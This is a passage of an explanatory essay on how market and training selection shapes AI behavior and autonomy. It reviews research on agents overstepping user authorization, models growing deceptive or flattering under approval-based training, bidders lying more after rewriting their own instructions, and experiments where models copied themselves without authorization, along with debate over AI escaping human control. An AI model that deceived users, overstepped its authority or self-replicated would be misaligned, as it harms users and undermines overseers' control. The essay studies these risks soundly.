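| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Nobody in the second market paid for wrong answers, but accuracy still collapsed because Claude needs to write out its working to get such problems right. Late prompts in that market included "Silence is mandatory," while late prompts in the first included "Double-check your calculations."

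The agents never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and remembered nothing from earlier rounds, so none of them could have adapted. Each kept the same prompt for as long as it lasted. But an agent whose prompt happened to discourage explanations spent less, stayed solvent and was more likely to become a parent. As with Alchian's travelers, the population changed because only some members remained.

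The "no selection" condition tests whether Claude makes prompts more thorough whenever it rewords them, which would raise accuracy even without market selection. In this condition, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied randomly chosen ones. Accuracy rose to 67 percent. With only ten runs, that rise was not statistically significant, but it is about half the size of the rise in the market with fines. The fairest estimate of the fines' effect is therefore the 27-point difference between 67 and 94 percent. In the token market, accuracy ended 57 points below the "no selection" condition.

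In a population of 20, one prompt can also take over by luck. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. But luck doesn't explain the direction of the change, since the most accurate token-market run ended no higher than the least accurate run in the market with fines.

The experiment is less informative about real products. Agents passed on only prompts, so it doesn't show how selection works among checkpoints, where training can change what a model can do. The payments were also invented. A customer who checked the sums would soon stop paying for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten, so the token market best resembles work that nobody checks. Pilgrim and colleagues supplied the one concrete example they intended to add to a mostly abstract debate, but how often or how fast this happens in real markets remains unknown.

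### The equation for correlated traits

Pilgrim and colleagues explain the fall in accuracy with an idea from evolutionary biology, citing Lande and Arnold's 1983 work on correlated traits. The standard equation is Δz = Gβ. Here Δz is the change in the population's average traits over one generation. The selection gradient β measures how strongly each trait affects success when the other traits stay the same. G is the covariance matrix, which records how much each trait varies by inheritance and how far the traits vary together. For two traits, the equation becomes:

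- Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂
- Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Trait 1 is token use and trait 2 is accuracy, both measured in standard deviations, so G₁₁ and G₂₂ are 1 and G₁₂ is the correlation between the traits, which was 0.82 across the 1,751 agents in the experiment. If the market selects against token use with a gradient of −0.5 and does not select directly on accuracy, token use falls by 0.5 standard deviations per generation and accuracy falls by 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41 standard deviations.

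According to the equation, holding accuracy steady takes a gradient of +0.41 on accuracy. Token use then changes by −0.5 + 0.82 × 0.41, or about −0.16, so it falls only about a third as much as it would otherwise.

These numbers illustrate the method and don't predict the experiment's results. The 0.82 describes how agents behaved, while G should include only variation that new agents inherit. If agents inherited half the variation in both traits, with the same correlation, both changes would be half as large. G can also change. If a developer gave the agents a calculator, they could be accurate in very few tokens, and the correlation might disappear.

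Even when scores on an alignment test correlate strongly with what people want, some beliefs that score well can be harmful. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) describes a simulation without language models, in which each model holds a set of "beliefs". Every belief has a test score and a true value to the world, and models with higher scores leave more copies. If scores and values follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the share of beliefs that score well but do harm is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π. At a correlation of 0.8, that is about 10 percent of all beliefs, or one in five of those that score well.

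### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

Selection can also act on a model's weights. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, each of whom picked the version they preferred, and training made the model more likely to produce the majority's choice. A second method also taught the model to predict what the audience thought of each version.

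The researchers had told the models to be truthful. They used another AI model, GPT-4o, to look for harmful content before and after training. The table shows results for the second method. A win rate of 50 percent means no improvement over the untrained model.

| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
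| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one example, Qwen or Llama described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not specify a material. In another, the trained model raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80.

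The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7 percent. Some of the increases are also small in absolute terms. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 13, but its sales hardly increased, so deception wasn't producing success in that case.

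El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of by biography. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18 percent on average, and populist rhetoric in elections by 19 percent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell by about 6 percent. Training for approval made the models more persuasive in every task, but the harms that came with it varied with the audience.

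Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons. That test measured only which pitch people preferred. Real buyers can also check a seller's claims and return a product that doesn't match them, which El and Zou acknowledge might reduce the incentive to invent details.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the agents knew what they were competing for. Six models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder knew its own abilities, costs and deadlines, while the client, played by GPT-4o, knew only what the bidders told it. After a session, the agent reviewed what had happened, including its opponent's moves, and rewrote its own instructions.

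When the instructions didn't mention deception, rewriting them once raised the six models' average win rate from 6 to 37 percent. The average share of their turns that contained something deceptive rose from 48 to 63 percent. But the bidders had told at least one falsehood in 84 to 94 percent of sessions from the start, so the experiment shows an increase in existing deception.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, a game theory term for a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Testing for this stability would take a mixed population and many generations, but their agents revised their instructions only once and nobody removed the losers. The experiment therefore involved individual agents learning, not the selection that Pilgrim and colleagues studied.

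Asking agents to prioritize honesty when they revised their instructions had mixed results. Gemini won every bid and was deceptive in only about 40 percent of its turns. Yet Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents given no guidance, putting more falsehoods into fewer turns. A real client might ask for references or refuse to hire a bidder who had lied before.

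### The 512 users who copy successful peers

Users can also do the selecting. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users, each with an assistant based on a Claude, Gemini or GPT model. Each user told their assistant to act either selfishly or for the collective good. The models had written strategies for both instructions as code, so the researchers could run thousands of generations with little compute.

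The assistants played three games about shared resources. In the simplest, each player can keep one unit or contribute it to a fund that doubles the money and splits it equally. If everyone contributes, everyone ends up with two units. But in a group of four, a contributor gets back only half of their own unit, and in a group of 64 only about 3 percent of it.

After each generation, every user compared payoffs with one random peer. The chance of copying the peer's model and instruction was 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where *d* is the peer's payoff minus the user's own, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. A user had a 55 percent chance of copying a peer who was ahead by 0.2 and a 45 percent chance of copying one who was behind by 0.2. This preference for success is mild, but the simulation ran for 2,000 generations. Welfare in the table is the group's total payoff, scaled from 0 percent for the worst possible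 result to 100 percent for the best.

| Game | Collective instructions, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective instructions, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In large groups, selfish assistants took over and nearly everyone did badly. Small groups did better partly because some of them, by chance, contained only cooperative assistants, and users in those groups earned enough that others copied them. If half the assistants in the population are cooperative, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of being all cooperative, while the chance for a group of 64 is effectively zero.

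Every assistant in this model already acts without approval, because the decisions come too fast for users to review. The simulation can therefore show which goals users give autonomous assistants, but not whether users would come to prefer more autonomous ones. It also leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and any chance for users to agree on rules. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of possible risks rather than a forecast.

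### Whether paying for finished tasks raises autonomy

The equation for correlated traits suggests how autonomy could rise even if customers don't reward it directly. Suppose the inherited correlation between acting without asking and finishing tasks is 0.4. If customers reward finished tasks with a selection gradient of 0.5, acting without asking increases by 0.2 standard deviations per generation. If the correlation is −0.4, it decreases by the same amount. Whether autonomy rises therefore depends on the sign of the correlation, and the evidence on that is mixed.

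*OverAct* (2026) provides some support for a positive correlation between completing tasks and overstepping authority. It tested how often seven models used tools beyond what the user had authorized. GLM-5.2 completed the most tasks and was among the models that overstepped most, while DeepSeek-v3 completed the fewest and overstepped least. But two models at the extremes of a group of seven are weak evidence, and all seven stayed almost perfectly within their authority when requests were precise.

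A larger test found no such relationship. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, ran 286 tasks on 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and agent software. Agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of runs, and the combinations that finished more tasks did not overstep more or less often. Three of the four models finished about 95 percent of tasks, so there was little variation in completion to correlate with overstepping. The fourth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, finished the fewest tasks and also consulted the user least, whereas the argument implies that models that consult less should finish more.

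Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6 percent of runs in which they did not. Across the 24 combinations, consulting and overstepping had a correlation of −0.57. If agents inherited both traits with that correlation, a selection gradient of −0.5 on consulting would raise overstepping by about 0.29 standard deviations. A company that selected for fewer interruptions could therefore also get more unauthorized actions.

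The closest experiment with training had the opposite result. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a coding model on deliberately vague requests, with a simulated user who could supply the missing details. When they rewarded the model for succeeding and for following users' preferences, but not for the quality of its questions, it came to rely on the user more. It increasingly asked things the user didn't know or would have to research. Questions could help it succeed, and the reward included no penalty for bothering the user.

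With added penalties for burdensome questions, the model went from asking in about half of the vague coding tasks to asking in all of them, and it still seldom asked when the request was precise.

Training can also accidentally make a model ask fewer useful questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trained models to ask as many questions as they needed to work out what a speaker was referring to. In one run, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84 percent of the cases that needed two or three. Models trained with the same method in other runs kept asking, so chance played a part.

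Researchers sometimes select for independence openly. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) reports how often an agent involves the user and treats a lower rate as better, on the grounds that fewer interruptions mean more satisfied users.

The correlation is probably positive for some jobs and negative for others. Asking questions helps when the request is vague and the user answers at once, as Sun and colleagues' simulated user did, but it hurts when the instructions are complete or when work has to stop overnight until the user wakes up and answers. Paying for finished tasks should therefore favor autonomy most in long, unattended work, the kind companies now advertise.

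None of these experiments selects agents from a population for finishing tasks and tracks how often they ask the user questions. Pilgrim and colleagues' market could be adapted to do this by giving agents vague tasks and a simulated user, and paying them only for finished work. Varying how long the user takes to reply would show when asking no longer raises an agent's earnings. A condition without selection would show how much of any change came from rewording the prompts.

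## What the cases share and where they differ

In all seven cases, people or payment rules kept some versions and dropped others, but autonomy rose in only some of them.

| Case | Measure | Who or what did the selecting | Speed | Autonomy | Had anyone decided on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | Clicks, then viewing time and interactions | Company staff, using A/B tests | Years between changes of metric | Barely changed | Staff chose the metrics, but not all their effects |
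| GPT-4o's April 2025 update | Ratings and daily return | OpenAI staff | About a month between versions | Unclear | They chose the release, but apparently not the flattery |
| ChatGPT, 2022 to 2026 | No single one: usage, costs and rivals all mattered | OpenAI's management | Eleven main steps in under four years | Rose | Yes, as early as 2016 |
| Cursor | Accepted suggestions and lasting edits | Training, then engineers | Cycles of 1.5 to 5 hours | Fell in Tab; fell in Composer until engineers intervened | Yes, through the rewards |
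| SWE-bench and time horizons | Tasks finished without help | AI labs | Months between models | Rose, but mostly for other reasons | SWE-bench's creators named it as an aim |
| Claude Code | Approvals, interruptions and harm | Users, then Anthropic | Weeks for habits, five months from preview to default | Rose | Yes |
| Pilgrim and colleagues' markets | Payments minus fines or fees | Bankruptcy | 25 rounds | Not measured | No, the researchers set only the payments |

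OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately made ChatGPT and Claude Code more autonomous, and Cursor's engineers set how readily Tab and Composer act. The claim that nobody decided is more accurate for side effects, such as the anger in Facebook's feed. In the two clearest cases of unplanned change, autonomy fell. Composer began asking questions instead of editing code, and Meta's chatbots trained on heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions. These examples may be unrepresentative, though, because a company is more likely to notice an agent that stops working than one that does slightly more each month.

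### The levels of selection

Selection acts on several kinds of things at once, from a model's habits to whole companies.

| Level | Unit kept or dropped | Time scale | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | Tendencies to respond in a certain way | Minutes to hours | Rewards for particular actions |
| Choice among checkpoints | Saved versions of a model | Hours to weeks | Test scores |
| Release decisions | Versions offered to the public | Days to months | A/B tests, testers' opinions, safety reviews |
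| Users' settings and habits | Permission rules, modes and routines | Weeks to months | Time saved, interruptions, unpleasant surprises |
| Market share and funding | Products and companies | Months to years | Sales, usage, investors' expectations |
| Copying between companies | Features and designs | Weeks to years | A rival's visible success |

Weight updates are selection only in a loose sense, because they adjust one model without copying or discarding any. But developers can run this training inside a second loop that does copy and discard whole models. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes methods of this kind, and Krueger and colleagues used one in their experiments on hidden incentives.

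The levels can work against each other. Training was making Composer edit less, so Cursor's engineers changed the reward to make it edit more. A version of GPT-4o did better in A/B tests even though OpenAI's testers distrusted it.

They also run at different speeds. A five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 rounds a year, while a customer with an annual contract chooses once. Faster levels therefore have far more chances to change behavior, but one decision at a slower level can undo all of those changes. OpenAI made such a decision when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra the day before it launched Dots.

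### Adding up selection within and between companies

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, shows how selection at two levels combines. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives its usual form:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Applied to companies that start at the same size, the terms mean the following:

- *z* is a company's average level of some trait, and Δ*z* is the change in that average within the company.
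- *w* is the factor by which the company grows. A bar over a letter marks the average for the whole industry.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance between growth and the trait. It is positive when companies with more of the trait grow faster.
- E(*w*Δ*z*) is the average of each company's internal change multiplied by its growth.

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have 100 assistants in use. Some are "bold", meaning they act without asking, and the rest are cautious. Safety reviews and complaints lead both companies to replace some bold assistants with cautious ones, but customers prefer B, which has more bold assistants.

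| | Company A | Company B | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants at the start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Bold at the start | 20 (20%) | 80 (80%) | 100 (50%) |
| Assistants a year later | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Bold a year later | 16 (16%) | 114 (76%) | 130 (52%) |

Each company became more cautious by 4 percentage points, yet the industry became bolder by 2. In the equation, *w* is 1 for A and 1.5 for B, so w̄ is 1.25. The covariance is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of their averages, or 0.7 − 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.075. The second term is the average of 1 × (−0.04) and 1.5 × (−0.04), or −0.05. Dividing both terms by 1.25 shows that selection between companies added 6 points and selection within them took away 4, for a net increase of 2.

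The net result depends partly on how strongly customers favor B. With these starting shares, the industry becomes bolder only if B ends the year more than 31 percent larger than A.

It also depends on how much the companies differ. If they had started with 40 and 60 percent bold assistants, B would have to end the year more than 2.3 times as large as A. *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* makes this point more generally, for groups of cooperators and cheaters. The covariance equals the variance between groups multiplied by the effect of the trait on growth, so it is zero when all groups are alike.

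Copying between companies therefore weakens selection by customers, who can't choose between identical products. But it can also change the industry directly. If A adopted B's original mix of assistants, the industry's bold share would rise from 50 to 80 percent without any customer switching.

Finally, the number of rounds matters. If each company went through four rounds of internal selection in a year, and each round cut its bold share by 4 points, the total reduction would be 16 points, while customers would still add only 6 points.

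The second term also includes redesign, because Frank defines that term as everything beyond selection. If both companies changed a default setting and this raised their bold shares by 10 points, the change within companies would go from −4 to +6, and the industry would become bolder by 12 points. Anthropic made this kind of change when it made auto mode the default. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies the equation to firms and adds separate terms for human staff, AI agents and the interactions between them. But that version has no term for redesign, so it would leave out much of what happened in Claude Code.

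The equation can't forecast what real companies will do. Frank quotes critics who dismiss it as a tautology. He agrees that it is true by definition, but argues that separating selection from other changes is still useful. To apply it to the AI industry, researchers would need to know how independently each company's assistants act. Companies don't report this in a comparable form.

### Where the evolutionary description fits badly

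In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich respond to Hendrycks's prediction of selfish AI. They argue that Lewontin's three conditions are minimal, and that evolution can meet them while being only marginally Darwinian. In typical biological evolution, variation is mostly small and undirected, traits pass from parents to offspring, and nobody plans the outcome.

AI development differs on all of these points. Engineers can partly predict what a change will do, and they can swap out a whole component at once, as Anthropic did when it replaced most permission prompts with a classifier. Companies also borrow from rivals, as Meta borrowed from OpenClaw for Muse, so one product can inherit from many others. Most importantly, the people who choose what to keep can anticipate the consequences. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition between AI products need not favor selfishness, because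 the outcome depends on what those people want.

GPT-4o's flattery and Composer's evasive questions showed that developers' foresight had clear limits in practice. But OpenAI and Cursor could notice these problems and correct them, which blind evolution can't do.

The small number of companies is another problem for the comparison. If three companies grow at rates that have nothing to do with autonomy, there is still a one in six chance that the most autonomous grows fastest and the least autonomous slowest. A lawsuit or a shortage of chips could easily outweigh customers' preferences.

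New companies also have no obvious ancestors. The basic Price equation does not account for them, but Frank describes an extension that does. In the invented industry, if a newcomer supplied 10 percent of the following year's assistants and all of them were bold, the bold share would be 56.8 percent instead of 52 percent.

The differences would grow if AI systems designed their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this as a branching tree of programs in which humans decide how much computing power each one gets. Harris measures fitness by that allocation and shows that fitness need not rise over time, because a successful program may design poor successors. Fitness does approach the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has some minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies. A company that keeps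 its previous version, as OpenAI did with GG, has a similar safeguard.

Harris also finds that if deceiving human evaluators earns a program extra resources, selection favors deception along with real ability. He suggests using objective tests instead of human judgment, but SWE-bench, an objective test, gave no credit for asking a necessary question.

### How learning and search change the speed

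*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares evolution by selection alone with two faster kinds. In its example, the best strategy changes from taking some action 40 percent of the time to taking it 60 percent of the time. Only one in 10,000 members of the population already uses the new strategy. The table shows the average number of generations needed to eliminate 99 percent of the loss in population growth caused by not following the best strategy.

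| Kind of adaptation | How behavior changes | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Behavior stays fixed in each line, and better-suited lines spread | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Each generation also closes 10 percent of the gap through learning and passes this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | Before learning, an agent also tries a random change that closes up to half the gap | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | The agent tries ten such changes and keeps the best | 3.9 |

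Pilgrim and colleagues' market was close to the Darwinian kind, since no agent learned. Cursor's training is closer to the Lamarckian kind, because each checkpoint inherits what earlier ones learned. Under Lo and Zhao's chosen settings, learning beats selection alone in the long run only if each generation closes more than about 8 percent of the gap, and the exact figure depends on those settings.

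Faster adaptation doesn't help if the evaluator has the wrong target. Suppose the best share is 60 percent but the evaluator rewards agents for approaching 65. The agents settle at 65 percent, and trying more variants only gets them there sooner. Competition can eventually correct the error if some rivals have kept the right behavior, but Lo and Zhao's formula implies that each hundredfold reduction in the remaining loss takes about 430 generations. With a target of 80 percent, it would take about 22 generations. Small errors last longest because they put a product at little disadvantage, so a metric that slightly overvalues autonomy could persist for a long time despite competition.

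Eicher's simulation also suggests that the quality of a test matters more than how strictly developers apply it. The final share of harmful beliefs that scored well stayed between 19 and 21 percent as the strength of selection varied, but it fell from 35 percent to zero as the correlation between scores and true value rose from none to perfect.

### How the metric treats unwanted action

Where a score drove selection, autonomy depended largely on how heavily the score penalized unwanted actions. Penalties led Tab to make fewer suggestions and made Composer more hesitant. SWE-bench doesn't penalize wrong answers, so it favors always submitting an answer.

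*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows the same contrast in a mathematical model. Copies of an agent choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one choice, and only the copies that made it reproduce. If the environment always rewards the task, always pursuing the task is the best policy. If it rewards following the rule in 20 percent of generations, copies with that policy all die out the first time this happens, and they have about an 11 percent chance of lasting ten generations.

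The population grows fastest in the long run if 80 percent of copies pursue the task and 20 percent follow the rule. Any one copy then succeeds only 68 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if it always pursued the task. Mixing protects the population because all the copies face the same conditions.

Real penalties are rarely so severe, since a developer can retrain a model that behaves badly. But a penalty can still affect every copy of a model, as it did when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update for all users.

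Brennan and colleagues also show that a fixed penalty can become too small. If an agent gives tasks and rules fixed weights, a valuable enough task will outweigh any rule, even one that people never want it to break. For example, if engineers raised the reward in Cursor's simplified scheme for Tab tenfold, to 7.5, for a much larger task but left the penalty at 0.25, the threshold for acting would fall from 25 percent to about 3 percent.

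A better model can also act more often under the same metric. If the chance that a programmer will accept its suggestion at a given moment rises from 20 to 30 percent, it crosses Tab's threshold and should now show the suggestion. This may partly explain why GitHub's April 2025 release showed more suggestions even though users accepted a larger share of them.

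## Is gradually selected autonomy safer than designed autonomy?

Suppose two companies each sell an agent that answers customers' email all night without supervision. The first decided three years ago to build it and wrote down what it should and shouldn't do. The second never planned such an agent, but kept whichever version of its email assistant customers liked best until the assistant was working alone. The first company has a statement of purpose that outsiders can check, while the second has three years of experience with less autonomous versions.

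Comparisons like this one confuse the size of each step with whether anyone decided in advance where to stop. A company can plan an agent and still release it a little at a time, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Selection can also change a product sharply in a single update, as it did with GPT-4o. It is probably safest to set a limit in advance and approach it in small steps, though either the limit or the gradual approach can fail.

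### Small steps and domesticated AI

A company that changes one thing at a time can more easily tell what caused a new problem, and it can go back to the previous version. OpenAI began withdrawing GPT-4o's flattering update within days of releasing it, and Cursor's engineers changed Composer's reward when they saw the model making fewer edits. Small steps protect less well against risks that build up slowly, as the arithmetic for Claude Code showed.

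The philosophers Boudry and Friederich give a more general reason for optimism. They borrow biology's most common test of domestication, which counts animals as domesticated if people control their reproduction and feral once they escape that control. By this test, today's AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which models to build, release and retire. GPT-5, for example, did not come from GPT-4 copying itself and competing in the wild.

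The traits that spread depend partly on who controls reproduction. In the wild, an animal that takes food from its rivals tends to leave more offspring, but a dog that attacks people is likely to be put down. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's three conditions for selection, yet it has produced mostly meek animals. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. He shows that AI development counts as natural selection in the broad sense, then predicts the selfishness typical only of blind selection, where nobody chooses the survivors.

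A domesticated AI system isn't necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed lethal AI systems while keeping full control over which ones it copied. Darwin also described "unconscious selection," a case between deliberate breeding and natural selection, in which people change a breed without meaning to by favoring certain animals. GPT-4o's flattery fits that description well, because OpenAI didn't want a flatterer but kept the version that brought users back.

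Biologists disagree about how to define domestication. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, write that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. That makes "domesticated" an unreliable label for AI, but the argument depends more on the fact that people still choose which systems to copy.

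Aviation is Boudry and Friederich's main example of a competitive industry that became safer. Airlines investigate accidents thoroughly because passengers care about safety, and an airline that loses their trust can fail. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected competition to lower its standards.

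In these examples, selection depends on failures that everyone can see. A plane crash makes the news, and investigators can usually find the cause. But a travel assistant that falsely reports a booking, as the simulated one did, may get a high rating for it. Aviation is also a poor example of selection working alone, since Boudry and Friederich credit physics, systems engineering and regulation as well as competition. It looks more like careful design followed by strong selection against visible failures.

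They acknowledge that AI has a far wider range of uses than a reactor and that its workings are much more opaque. They respond to the opacity problem by noting that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. But those farmers sometimes got poisonous potatoes when a dormant gene became active again. Opacity may not make selection favor selfishness, but it can still let dangerous traits through.

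### What competition might favor

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to favor agents that deceive people, seek power and follow weak moral constraints. He argues that an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law." The two will behave identically most of the time, but the less constrained agent does better whenever it could gain from an undetected violation.

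He also expects oversight to weaken, because reviewers who have corrected nothing for months look like an unnecessary expense. A company whose AI has written good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year might ask it for a new campaign without such detail, then give it a bank account to pay for one. Companies that refused to delegate like this would lose to competitors that did.

The advantage of weak constraints depends on how often violations are detected. Breaking a rule pays on average when the gain is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A violation worth $1,000 with a $50,000 penalty pays only if that chance is below 2 percent. Competition therefore favors the less scrupulous agents Hendrycks describes mainly where detection is poor or penalties are small.

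Claude Code partly fits his account. Anthropic replaced most of the approval prompts with a classifier, which reduced human oversight but left some automated oversight in place.

Boudry and Friederich extend their optimism to rival governments, which may want killer robots but not ones that turn on their makers. They are surely right about what buyers want, but whether buyers can tell what they are getting is a harder problem. It is particularly hard with selected autonomy because nobody wrote down how independent the product was supposed to be, so an auditor has no specification to compare it with.

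An auditor could still read the metrics and rewards. Anyone who worked through Composer's reward could have predicted that it would ask questions to avoid risky edits. But Meta's formula for counting hearts contained nothing about saying goodbye, and auditors can find correlated traits like that one only by observing how a system behaves.

### Breeders, ecosystems and the exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 20, 2026) distinguishes two settings in which AI could evolve. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment without human control. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels is an AI researcher.

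One of their ecosystem examples is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody chose the winners, and such simulations have produced parasites, deception and arms races. By contrast, ChatGPT, Claude Code and the other commercial products all developed under breeder conditions.

But the three researchers don't find breeder conditions very reassuring, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. They point out that farmers bred animals for traits, such as milk yield, that had no effect on the farmers' control. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or get around restrictions. Imperfect control also selects for whatever evades it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

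Müller and colleagues objected that hobbyists, platforms and criminals all shape openly available models, which looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of which Quillette published in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He argued that selection by many different people still counts as breeding, as when thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central program. He added that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that every lineage will end up equally selfish.

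He also denied that ability brings a desire to escape, since chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But chess is a weak test, because a chess program can't affect who runs it or how they judge it, while an agent with access to email and a company's code sometimes can.

They also disagreed about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that write modified versions of themselves. Müller and colleagues saw it as moving toward an ecosystem. Boudry pointed out that an agent's chance of producing offspring depends mostly on benchmarks people chose, including SWE-bench. He is right that this is breeding, but SWE-bench's many flawed problems show that people can choose a test without knowing what it rewards.

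Boudry expects that if some AI systems went feral, the result would be an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe. He would still ban self-replicating agents in the wild.

Boudry then took the argument to PNAS in a letter titled *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but called the estimate of how close it is overstated. In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, defended their position on four points:

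- **Testing.** People will have to judge complex systems by their behavior, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. More useful systems also tend to be harder to control.
- **Deception.** A system that deceives people gains leverage over them, whether the deception evolved or came from training. It could use that leverage to gain abilities such as copying itself.
- **Timing.** They cite experiments in which models copied themselves without explicit prompting or authorization. They concede that this did not come from evolution, but think it makes an ecosystem scenario possible.
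- **The comparison with COVID-19.** They had warned of a "Wuhan moment," and Boudry objected that the coronavirus had already evolved in the wild for ages. They replied that their comparison concerned foresight, since experts knew the routes to a new pandemic beforehand and stricter rules could have narrowed them.

The point about testing is the most important one for products already on sale. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Even at half that rate, an agent would fail 500 times a day if it handled a million tasks daily. But this limit on testing applies to any neural network, including one that a company planned in every detail, so it gives no reason to prefer designed autonomy.

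Müller and colleagues also appeal to precaution, but they claim too much. They hold that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst that experts think possible. The principle they quote in support, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, is weaker. Under it, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but measures that cost too much can still be rejected.

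In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it is measurable. They propose checking an AI system for five properties: whether it can start new copies, whether its memories or code persist in them, how variants arise, what selects among them, and what the system can access outside itself. An agent that rewrites its own instructions and rents its own servers would raise concern on most of these, even if it were no more capable than one that did neither.

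Both sides want to prevent uncontrolled evolution and disagree mostly about how near it is. For agents that companies still choose and release, the more pressing disagreement is about how well those companies can judge what they are selecting.

### What a written goal adds

Deliberate design lets people examine an agent's limits before anyone uses it. If a company writes that its agent may draft refunds but not issue them, a tester can try to make it issue one, and a customer can object to the rule. When autonomy is selected gradually, people usually discover such a limit only after it has been crossed.

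But written instructions can be wrong. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an incident at a university lab that used six agents for its daily work. The main agent had guidelines to ask first about anything it was uncertain of, but also to "be resourceful before asking." The system did not enforce a priority between these instructions, and the agent took an unauthorized step. Anyone who read the guidelines could have noticed the conflict, but nobody had resolved it.

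Clear instructions make coding agents less likely to overstep their task, according to Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code harmless jobs and counted how often it did things outside the scope of the job, such as deleting unrelated files. It never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it did so in 17.1 percent of otherwise matching tasks without that statement. Removing the statement increased overstepping by roughly 12 to 17 percentage points with every underlying model they compared.

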